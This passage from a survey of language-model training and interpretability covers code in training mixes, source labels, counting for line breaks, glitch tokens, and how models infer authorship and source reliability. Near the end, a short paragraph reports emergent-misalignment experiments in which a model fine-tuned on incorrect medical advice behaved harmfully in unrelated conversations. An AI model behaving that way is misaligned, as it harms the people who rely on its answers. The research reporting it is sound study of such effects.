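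Developers have long added code to training data partly because they expect it to improve general reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a mix with about 25% code gave the best overall results, and that more than 75% sharply lowered scores on knowledge tests. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) put the best share for language tasks at 15–25%, but that estimate came mainly from comparing existing models, which differ in many other ways.

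Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguished pure programs, without comments or explanations, from documents that mix code with prose, such as worked problems in finance or science. Earlier studies had treated both as code. They trained models on a 10-trillion-token corpus with and without the pure programs, keeping the mixed documents in both cases. When they removed the programs, they scaled up the other data to replace them.

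Training on pure code greatly improved programming, as expected, but lowered performance on mathematical benchmarks by 14.38% overall. The drop was mostly on competition-style problems, with little on simple word problems. Zhao and colleagues argue that the reasoning gains in earlier studies came largely from the mixed documents. In a separate test, they removed the mathematics instead and found that it had improved competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17.30%.

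These figures measure the value of code relative to whatever replaces it. For hard mathematics, a token of pure code was worth less than an average token of the other data. This doesn't show that code interferes with mathematical reasoning, because the model without pure code was trained on more mathematics.

*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports a benefit from training on code, whereas Zhao and colleagues found harm. The study trained small models, leaving out one dataset at a time. Removing a collection of GitHub code raised the loss on mathematical answers as well as on code. That collection includes programmers' comments, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. They also used different measures, and a lower loss on written solutions doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

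The effect of a training mix may also depend on model size. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. At 240 million parameters, mixtures that raised scores on one test often lowered them on similar tests. At 1 billion parameters, scores on similar tests tended to rise together. The larger models were also trained on more than four times as many tokens, so size may not be the only reason. Probably no single share of code is best for every model and skill.

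### Labelling the source

The mixture rule divides prediction into identifying the source of a text and predicting what comes next in text from that source. A label at the start of a document makes the source much easier to identify. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document begins with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% has no labels, so that the model learns to work without them.

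For an ideal predictor, a label can save only a few bits per document, as in the earlier example of prose and logs. Even a label shared by one document in a million could save at most about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token in a 1,000-token document. A large benefit would therefore have to come from helping an imperfect model learn faster.

Detailed labels do seem to have this effect. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other labels also speed up training if they are specific enough. With detailed domain labels, a model needed about 80 billion tokens to overtake one trained on 100 billion without labels. A probe could also identify a document's topic slightly more accurately from a model trained with detailed labels than from one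 trained with coarse ones.

*Beyond URLs* also tested labels at the end of documents, where the model has to predict them, and this too saved about 20 billion tokens. A label at the start reduces the model's need to infer the source, while one at the end gives it more reason to. Since both helped, the benefit may come from learning which documents belong together rather than from skipping the inference.

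Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text from artificial grammars, with and without labels that gave partial information about the grammar. It describes the inference with a version of the mixture rule:

P(grammar | text) = sum over labels of P(label | text) × P(grammar | text, label)

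Models trained with labels became better at the second factor and worse at the first. On unlabelled text, their average next-token loss was about the same as that of the other models, but their grammatical accuracy was lower when the prompt gave little evidence about the label and higher when it gave plenty.

Models that could read hidden facts about a text's source from a label became worse at inferring those facts, which is experimental evidence that ordinary training teaches models to infer them. But the experiments used artificial grammars, and a web address is a much less precise label because one site can have thousands of authors.

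### Text models as compressors of images and sound

A model's loss can also measure how well it compresses a file. A method called arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to produce a compressed file whose length in bits is almost exactly the total log loss. A computer with the same model can then recover the original. In 2023, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied this method to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and mainly textual training data. The compressed sizes, as shares of the originals, were:

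| Data | Chinchilla | Specialised format |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 43.4% | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

For speech, Chinchilla's average loss was about 1.3 bits per byte, compared with 8 bits for a model that gives every byte value the same probability. Neighbouring pixels and sound samples tend to have similar values, so a model could get much of this improvement by predicting each value from recent ones, without needing to recognise a face or a spoken word.

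*Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) points out that the images were greyscale. The same method can treat a colour image as three separate greyscale images, but it then misses the connections between the colours. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes a disagreement over whether to count the model as part of the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla would add 140 gigabytes. The added size matters for saving disk space, but much less for the question of transfer, because training on text is unlikely to have stored the test images and recordings in the model.

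Transfer was much weaker in a later test. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) trained small transformers on the raw bytes of text, images, audio or combinations of them. A model whose training included audio compressed new audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But models failed to beat standard compressors on kinds of data missing from their training. Training one model on several kinds of data made it only slightly worse at each. Chinchilla was far larger and had different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison why it did better.

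### Which parts of the network transfer

Much of the benefit of training on automata seems to come from the attention layers. When Lee and colleagues reset one type of layer after the warm-up and then trained on text or code, resetting attention did the most harm. They also found that about 1% of heads in untrained networks matched repeated tokens, as induction heads do, compared with roughly 22% after training on automata. Finding an earlier match doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it is useful in a grid, a program or a novel.

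The feed-forward layers played a larger role in other experiments. Jiang and colleagues kept only one type of layer from the warm-up and reset the rest. Keeping attention worked best for pure Java code, but keeping the feed-forward layers worked best for prose. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, keeping the feed-forward layers made results on web text worse. The two studies used different artificial sequences for the warm-up, which may explain the disagreement.

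Some of what a network learns from an artificial source can hurt its later performance. After training on duplicate removal, Jiang and colleagues' small transformer scored 18.9% on the retrieval task when it kept all its layers, but 88.9% when it kept only attention. They then combined those attention layers with feed-forward layers from a network trained on Rule 110. The combined network averaged 89.3% on four tasks, compared with 80.6% for the better of the two warm-ups on its own. Useful operations can therefore be in separate parts of a network, even if the network uses them together.

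A source can also provide useful training without resembling the data that follows. Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, trained a network to fill in missing tokens, first in artificial sequences and then in chemical formulas written as text. Bracket sequences, which resemble the branches in these formulas, gave the biggest early advantage, but it soon faded. Reversing lists, which has no obvious connection to chemistry, led to the best predictions of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, with 4.8% less error than training without artificial sequences. On the smallest dataset, four of the five artificial tasks made predictions worse. When the network wasn't trained to fill in chemical formulas, long training on artificial sequences was often worse than none.

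A network can reuse an attention head for automata and prose even if it represents an automaton's rule and a writer's habits differently. Lee and colleagues also took a model trained only on automata and tested it on web text, replacing each distinct token in a passage with an automaton token. The model could use patterns of repetition but not the meanings of the words. Early in training, its loss on the text fell slightly, and a model trained only on text improved slightly on automata. With more training, progress on one kind of data stopped helping with the other.

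## How large models represent layout, encodings and other machine-shaped text

Some mechanisms in large language models work across very different kinds of text, and the best-documented one deals with layout. Source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of limited length, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues traced how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

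### Why wrapped text rewards counting

In wrapped text, a new line starts when the next word would go past the limit. Suppose a line holds 13 words on average. A model that knew only this average would give a line break a probability of 1/13 after each word, and its loss from predicting where the breaks fall would be about 5 bits per line. A model that could count characters and knew the next word would have almost no such loss.

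Even very small models learn some of this skill. In earlier work, Michaud and colleagues took the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and grouped its predictions by how training on each one would change those parameters. Predictions of line breaks in wrapped text formed one of the top 400 groups.

Counting characters is difficult for a language model because tokens vary in length and the model receives them only as integers. In the main example from Gurnee and colleagues, the limit is 50 characters per line and the unfinished line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with its preceding space, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs 4 and fits on the line.

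The limit is a hidden state of the source, because it never appears in the text. An earlier line in the example is 49 characters long, so the limit is at least 49. The next word, "the", would have made that line 53 characters long, so the limit is at most 52. With a limit of 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit. Even an ideal predictor might therefore be slightly unsure, and Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79.

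### How Haiku counts characters

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

The vectors Haiku assigns to tokens before its first layer already carry information about each token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers approximately add up these lengths. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the last line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Suppose a head switches after 4 tokens and can then cover 8 more. Tokens average about 4 characters, so strong attention to the line break indicates about 16 characters, while no attention to it indicates at least 12 tokens, or about 48 characters. The head then adjusts this estimate if the tokens it attends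 to are longer or shorter than average.

Different heads switch at different points, and their sum is more accurate than any one of them. The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. A linear probe fitted to the whole residual stream at this stage reaches an R² of 0.985.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the counts in order along a twisting curve, a little like a coiled spring, although that high score could suggest a straight line. They averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the curve appeared within them. The researchers' sparse dictionary had broken this curve into ten features, each active over one stretch of it. For example, one responded to counts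 of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65.

A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without long vectors or many directions, although it makes some distant counts look slightly alike. On a straight line, keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish would make the vector for 150 enormously longer than the vector for 1, which is a problem because transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors. Using a separate direction for each count would require 150 directions.

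### Comparing the count with the width and the next word

At each line break, Haiku records the length of the line that just ended. Other attention heads compare this width with the current count by rotating one curve against the other. One of these heads aligns each count with a slightly larger width, so for any line width, it attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, attention could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the limit.

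One head alone is too imprecise to track how many characters remain in the line, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. Haiku combines several heads whose responses peak at different distances from the end of the line. Together, these heads represent the number of characters remaining along another curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

Meanwhile, other parts of the model predict the next word. About 90% of the way through the layers, the model represents that word's length and the number of characters left on the line in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a simple classifier based on this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of its errors came from Haiku predicting the wrong next word.

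Haiku also has features for lines that ended early. If a line stopped 8 characters short of the limit, the next word must have been too long for that space, which helps the model predict the first word of the new line.

This mechanism falls short of ideal prediction. Near the end of a line, an ideal predictor would shift the probability of every word too long to fit to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions on the same text with and without line breaks and found no sign that it does this. They also did not work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

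### Interventions and visual illusions

Experiments show that Haiku uses both the count and the number of characters remaining to predict line breaks. Deleting the six directions that hold the count greatly increased Haiku's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for a count of 42 in the aluminum example with the average activity for other counts, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Similar experiments on the characters remaining produced comparable results.

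The team first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching, without a sparse dictionary, and made little progress. They were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They knew what to probe for only after examining the dictionary's features.

Gurnee and colleagues used the same understanding to build what they call visual illusions. Software that compares two versions of a file marks each change with a pair of "@@" signs around the line numbers, and text from the file can follow on the same line. In such a listing, it can make sense to start counting after the "@@" instead of at the line break, and some of Haiku's counting heads attend to "@@" in these listings. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it there too,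 and the model predicted a line break much less strongly.

They then inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same place. Most pairs only moderately lowered the probability of a line break, which usually remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly, including ">>", "}}" and "||", are mostly used in code or to separate items in a list. The more a pair drew attention away from the line break, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. "@@" also caused Haiku to make errors when it was asked directly which of two texts was shorter. A mechanism that helps with one source can thus cause errors in another, because the model uses some of the same attention heads for both.

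### Line breaks in open models

Haiku has had post-training, and outsiders can't inspect its weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated part of the study on freely available models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a break in the right place, and fitted linear probes for the count:

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
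|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across four sizes | 0.36 | 6 |

The Pythia models have had no post-training, so next-token prediction was enough to teach them to count. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, despite having almost four times as many parameters as the 410-million-parameter Pythia, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that GPT-2's training data contained less text with this kind of formatting, but they did not test this by training models on different data.

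A model may also fail to predict line breaks well even when a probe can read the count from it. The probe worked about equally well in the two Pythia models, yet the larger one predicted far more breaks. The smaller model may be worse at comparing the count with the width, or at guessing the next word. In Gemma 3, by contrast, the probe scored only 0.49 on the version with 4 billion parameters, although every Gemma 3 model tested got at least 63.9% of the breaks right.

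The curve looked simpler than in Haiku. In every model except GPT-2, three directions explained at least 93.9% of the variance, whereas Haiku needed six to reach 95%. The count was also easiest to read somewhat later in the network than in Haiku, and never in the first two layers. These differences could come from the models themselves or from the narrower test, which used only one line width.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of spiral in the fifth layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variance. Unlike Sinii and Balagansky, they also ran interventions. Deleting those three directions sharply increased the model's errors, while deleting three random ones had little or no effect.

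They then asked whether a more regular spiral would improve the predictions. They trained small sets of added weights in two ways, one with the correct line breaks as the target and the other with only the shape of an ideal spiral. The error here is the distance between the model's line break and the correct place:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal spiral (R²) |
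|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the spiral | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training the spiral nearly halved the error, even though the model got no feedback on its predictions. But copying the improved spiral into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9, so a blurred count can't have been the original model's main problem. The training must also have changed something else. Copying activity from other directions or later layers recovered much of the improvement, though Todd and colleagues did not identify what that activity represents.

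Training on line breaks helped most when the text contained only one to three earlier lines as examples, reducing the error from 32.9 characters to 6.8. The original model may have been able to count reasonably well but needed more lines to detect that the text was wrapped, or at what width.

### How the counting curve forms in training

A model can't use the count until it can compare it with something, which raises the question of how training produces the parts together. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in artificial text.

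A curve for the character count appeared suddenly, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Early in training, deleting the directions that would later hold the count had no effect. As the curve formed, deleting them raised the loss more and more and suppressed the prediction of line breaks.

Chaudhari also found signs that training had been stuck near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat in most directions but slopes down in a few. When the model escaped, its attention weights changed in only a few directions. Smaller starting weights made the escape slower. This behavior resembles the plateaus that Varre and colleagues found in transformers learning to use more of the preceding tokens. However, every line in the artificial text had the same width, so this model, unlike Haiku, never had to infer the limit.

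### Features for Base64, hexadecimal and DNA

Many sources share the rule behind line breaks, but encoded strings such as Base64 need different predictions because almost none of their tokens are likely in prose. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study that made sparse dictionaries popular, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that models treat these strings separately. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens from The Pile, then built dictionaries of different sizes from the neurons' activity.

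Single neurons responded to a mixture of sources, and one was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionary's features were much more specific, with separate ones for DNA, Base64, hexadecimal, Arabic and Hebrew. The DNA feature increased the probability of tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". It was already active on the mark 5'-, which conventionally comes before a DNA sequence, and switching it off made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

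The number of Base64 features grew with the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 features had one, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three:

- One responded mainly to letters.
- One responded to single digits and gave a much lower probability to another digit. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is never followed by another digit.
- One responded to Base64 strings that encode ordinary text. It was especially active on "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in Base64.

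The last two features correspond to different parts of the process that produced the tokens. The digit feature reflects a tokenizer quirk unrelated to the encoded file, while the text feature reflects the file's contents, since text produces more predictable Base64 than compressed or random data. Even a one-layer model had learned both regularities, although it probably recognised common strings without decoding them.

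Bricken and colleagues found closely matching features in a second transformer that started from different random weights. Across the same text, the activity of the two Base64 features had a correlation of 0.85, and that of the two DNA features 0.92. Both transformers had the same design and training data, so this shows only that the result doesn't depend on the starting weights. A dictionary built from a version with shuffled weights mostly contained features for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. This result is more encouraging than the one Heap and colleagues later got from automatic scores, but it depends on the researchers' own reading of the features.

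Some features depended on oddities of the corpus. One predicted the full stop after "pone" in citations such as "pone.0082392", which refer to the journal PLOS ONE. This feature was active on 0.02% of all tokens because The Pile contains so many scientific papers.

### One countdown for many formats

A model can have separate features for each format and still share some mechanisms across formats. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B that works on prose, code-like strings and DNA.

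The first prompts were instructions, such as to write a 10-word sentence that ends in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached that length. Later prompts had no stated length, only two random Base64 strings of equal length. The model predicted that a third string would end at about the same point.

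To find where the model stored the length, the researchers used patching. They gave the model strings of 30 to 50 characters, but replaced its activity at each string's closing mark with activity from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings. It stored the lengths of DNA sequences, Base64 strings and requested sentences in a similar form, apart from a conversion factor between their units. The three attention heads compared length with position on matching curves, as in Haiku.

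Dunefsky and colleagues next searched 10,000 samples from The Pile and 5,000 chats for other text that produced the same pattern of activity. They found it near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cells in tables drawn with plain characters, lists of coin tosses, and SHA-256 hashes. A hash always has 64 characters, even though the characters themselves are unpredictable. If each character were one token, predicting where the hash ends would add about 7.5 bits to the loss of a model that used only the average length, and almost nothing to the loss of a model that counted.

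The researchers picked these examples by hand, and for most formats they measured activity without intervening on it. The model had also been through post-training, so the mechanism may not come only from predicting existing text. Their evidence is strongest for Base64, where patching changed the prediction. That evidence is consistent with the "@@" illusion, in which a head useful for file comparisons interferes with prose. In both cases the model has to recognise the format to determine the expected length, but it uses shared machinery to track how much of that length remains.

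Gurnee and colleagues also found features in Haiku for the row and column of a table cell, which help the model predict whether the cell will contain a number or a word. In larger tables, Haiku also represented row and column numbers along curves like the one for characters.

### Glitch tokens

Language models learn almost no useful structure for some tokens in their vocabulary, called glitch tokens. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison describes asking GPT-4 to repeat the string "davidjl" with a space in front and getting "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" instead. Rumbelow and Watkins first documented glitch tokens systematically in 2023, in GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), the tokens they found had vectors close to the average of all token vectors, and the models could not repeat them correctly.

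The usual explanation starts with how developers make a tokenizer. A program takes a sample of text, finds the most common pair of neighbouring characters and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, joining longer and longer pieces. A string that is very common in the sample can therefore get its own token, even if it comes from a single website.

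Willison suggests that the token "davidjl" comes from davidjl123, a user with 163,477 posts in a section of Reddit where people count upwards. These posts are as repetitive as a machine's log, though people wrote them. If developers then train the model on text with few or none of those pages, the token hardly ever appears. Training adjusts a token's input vector mainly when the token occurs, so this vector stays close to its random starting point.

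A second cause can operate even if both stages use the same text. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives the numbers of several tokens, which show the order in which the tokenizer's program created them, and how often each one occurred:

| Token | Number | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrome | 42066 | 8 |
| TheNitrome | 42089 | 0 |
| TheNitromeFan | 42090 | 0 |
| GoldMagikarp | 42202 | 0 |
| SolidGoldMagikarp | 43453 | 0 |

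The tokenizer created "TheNitrome" immediately before "TheNitromeFan", which suggests that the shorter string seldom appeared outside the longer name. Once the longer token existed, the tokenizer used it instead, so the shorter one was rarely used. *MUTANT* (2025) supports this explanation. It compares two tokenizers that were made from the same corpus and share the first 90% of their vocabularies. For the last 10%, one continued to join pieces of words, while the other switched to joining whole words into phrases. The model that used the first tokenizer had far more tokens that were poorly trained.

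*From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that 44% of the poorly trained tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, are variable names or parts of them. It attributes many of these to a few large software projects that repeat the same names, and proposes limiting their influence when building the tokenizer. In CodeGemma and a Qwen model for code, most of the poorly trained tokens are words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

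Glitch tokens caused by mismatched corpora are an accidental experiment in removing a source of text. The tokenizer's sample contained the source, so strings from it became tokens, but in its own training the model had little chance to learn what they mean. The vocabulary is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model has learned. The experiment is rough because researchers usually have to guess where a token came from and can't check how often it appeared in a commercial model's training data. Models released since glitch tokens were discovered have them too. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the troublesome strings into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

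## How large models represent who or what wrote the text

After recognising a text as ordinary prose, a model still has to infer the writer's habits and opinions, which the text rarely states. Researchers have found this information inside large models more often than they have shown that the models use it for prediction.

### Telling human text from AI text

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models distinguish text by people from text by language models. The study used three collections of German texts: short chat messages by students, articles from a local newspaper, and summaries of textbook chapters. Each human text had AI-written counterparts on the same topic. Nobody had published the students' messages, so the models could not have memorised them.

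Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and the post-trained version of each. Each prompt was a text followed by a question about whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock compared the probabilities of the two answers and fitted linear probes to the activations at the last position of the prompt.

The results can be expressed as the percentage of random pairs, each with one AI text and one human text, in which the AI text gets the higher score for "AI". Guessing would give 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the human text tends to score higher.

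| Method | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word counts | 89% | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| Linear probe, median | 83% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Base models' answers, median | 44% | 51% | 56% |
| Post-trained models' answers, median | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Word counts did at least as well as the probes. On the chat messages, even a probe on the average of the token vectors before the first layer reached 85%. The models do contain the information, but most of it could just reflect which words the text contains.

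The signal also transferred badly from news to chat. In the Gemma 3 models, a probe fitted to the newspaper articles did worse than chance on pairs of chat messages, ranking the AI text as more likely to be AI-written in only about 37% of them. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences reversed in the same way, so the cause lies in the texts. Some properties that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A single "AI text" direction can't handle this, but an ideal predictor could by inferring the genre as well as the author.

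The large commercial models that wrote the AI messages also failed to identify most of them. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Their confidence ratings were more informative than these labels. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked the AI message first in 69–90% of pairs, depending on the wording of the prompt.

### How post-training changed the answers

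Given identical prompts, the post-trained model ordered the texts less accurately than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop is equivalent to about ten percentage points for a model near chance. The drop varied widely with the prompt's wording, and only 8 comparisons showed one under all three wordings Laubrock tried. Many models also gave the same answer to nearly every text, so the percentages mostly reflect small shifts in probability.

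A general bias towards answering "human" can't produce a figure below 50%, because it changes the scores of all texts alike. On the chat messages, most post-trained models gave a higher "AI" score to texts with more long words, nouns and adjectives, but the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones.

To locate the change, Laubrock copied activity between two versions of the Apertus model, before and after supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, the base version ordered 62% of pairs correctly and the fine-tuned version 49%. Halfway through the network, copying the base version's activity for the question and the answer cue raised the fine-tuned version to 61%. Copying the base version's activity for the text instead gave 47%. By that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text to answer the question more than how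 it represented the text. In earlier layers, activity for the text accounted for part of the difference in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

Laubrock next tested whether a few labelled examples could set the direction of the answers. The study fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles labelled as human or AI:

| Labels in training | Similar news articles | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
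|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Over 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Random | 54% | 48% | 51% | 44% |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbooks but made the answers on chats worse than chance, as expected from the reversed cues. Across individual chat messages, the answers correlated more strongly with the scores of a news probe fitted to the base model (rank correlation 0.68) than with those of a word-based classifier fitted to the same news (0.32). Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected the answers to something the base model already represented.

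Post-training can also improve a judgment. When asked about statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the Apertus base model scored the true statement above the false one in only 27% of pairs, although a probe could separate them perfectly. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers were nearly perfect too. Laubrock found thousands of true-or-false questions in the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but no questions about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. This may explain why judgments of truth improved and judgments of authorship did not, though the fine-tuning data differ in many other ways.

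Recognising one's own writing is a different task, and post-training seems to help with it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites earlier findings that some post-trained models can identify text they generated, while base models can't. It attributes this to the models recognising the assistant character that post-training gave them.

All these experiments measure how a model answers a direct question. Laubrock's results show that authorship can be decoded and that training can make a model use it in an answer, but the experiments don't test whether authorship information affects ordinary next-token prediction.

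### Recognising individual authors

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model was trained on 643,041 tokens until its loss reached the same level as the others'. They then measured every model's prediction loss on books left out of training. For every author, in all ten repetitions, the model trained on that author's other books had the lowest loss.

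They also tested the fifteenth Oz book, which the publisher credited to L. Frank Baum but scholars now generally attribute to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The model trained on Thompson's books predicted it better than the model trained on Baum's. Comparing the two models' predictions also identified the right author for books set outside Oz, so the models had not relied only on the names of characters and places in the series.

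Comparing losses in this way is the weighting step of the mixture rule, carried out with eight real specialists. Small differences in loss add up quickly. If two authors are equally likely at the start and one author's model has a loss lower by 0.01 bits per token, then after 1,024 tokens the difference is about 10 bits, which gives odds of roughly 1,200 to 1 for that author.

Stropkay and colleagues trained new models on altered texts to find out which words provide this evidence. Models trained only on content words, such as nouns and verbs, reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. Models trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished five, and those trained only on parts of speech distinguished three. Vocabulary therefore matters a lot, but authors also differ in how they use words that reveal little about a book's subject.

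This experiment shows that a book contains ample evidence about its author and that knowing the author improves prediction. It can't show that one model trained on all eight authors infers which of them wrote a page, because each model was trained on only one author.

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, looked for authorship signals inside a single network, an encoder, which processes a whole passage at once instead of predicting its next token. They trained several versions of the same encoder to match academic passages by the same authors. One version averaged each passage's token vectors before comparing two passages, while another compared the passages token by token. The first found only 12% of the matching passages in its top 20 results, compared with 49% for the second.

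Probes for average word length, punctuation and common function words scored nearly the same in both versions, and in an encoder not trained on authorship, so the difference did not come from how easily a probe could read the writers' style. In patching experiments, the information needed to match authors was present by about layer 10 in the averaging version and by about layer 16 in the token-by-token version.

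Those depths need confirmation. If patching replaces every vector in a layer, all later layers should give exactly the same result as for the copied passage, whichever layer is patched, so it is unclear why the effect depended so strongly on depth. This problem doesn't affect the probe finding that both versions contained similar information about style but one used it much less effectively.

### Inferring a writer's traits

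People reveal their age, background and location through details they mention in passing. In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments by real Reddit users and asked it for personal details such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right in up to 85% of cases. Both the result and the model are now old. The study also tested what a post-trained model could work out when asked, so it doesn't show that the model makes such guesses while predicting ordinary text.

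A 2024 experiment came closer to showing that a model uses this kind of information. Yida Chen and colleagues fitted probes that could read a user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of a chat version of Llama 2 during a conversation. When they changed the activity along the probes' directions, the model's replies to the user changed too. The evidence is similar to that for player skill in Karvonen's chess model, except that the Llama model had been through post-training and the conversations were largely synthetic.

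*Whether, Not Which* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models using passages designed with clinical expertise to convey feelings without emotion keywords. Probes for emotion scored the same on both kinds of model. Post-training rearranged the activity associated with emotion but did not create the information, so next-token prediction must have been enough to produce it. However, an emotion in a passage can belong to a character rather than the writer, and a probe alone can't show that the model's predictions depend on this information.

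### Trusting some sources more than others

Some sources are more reliable than others, and a model could lower its loss by learning which. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in 2023 by fine-tuning language models on definitions of invented names, each with one of two meaningless tags in front. Definitions with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while definitions with the second did not. They then trained the models on new definitions, some with each tag, without any questions and answers. The models later answered questions more accurately about the new names whose definitions had the reliable tag.

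Training had therefore changed how much the models learned from each source, although nothing in the text described either source as trustworthy. The tag affected later answers, which is evidence that the models use information about the source. But the tags, like the labels in the metadata experiments, marked the source far more clearly than most web pages do.

Joshi and colleagues proposed in the same year that models connect truthfulness with a kind of author. Encyclopaedias and scientific papers share a formal style and are usually accurate, so a model could group them and treat accuracy as a property of the group. They reported that a probe could predict from a question alone whether the model's answer would be true. Fine-tuning on true answers in some subjects also made answers in other subjects more truthful. In experiments with artificial arithmetic, truthfulness carried over to new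 cases only when the truthful sources had something in common.

The probe result shows only that the information can be decoded. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence, but it can't establish that the model represents a truthful author, because training might have encouraged more careful answers in general.

Later experiments on emergent misalignment tested the reverse case. Researchers fine-tuned a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect medical advice, and the model then behaved harmfully in unrelated conversations. This would make sense if the bad answers acted as evidence about the kind of person giving them. But incorrect medical advice is also harmful, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of truthfulness.

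### Selecting one character

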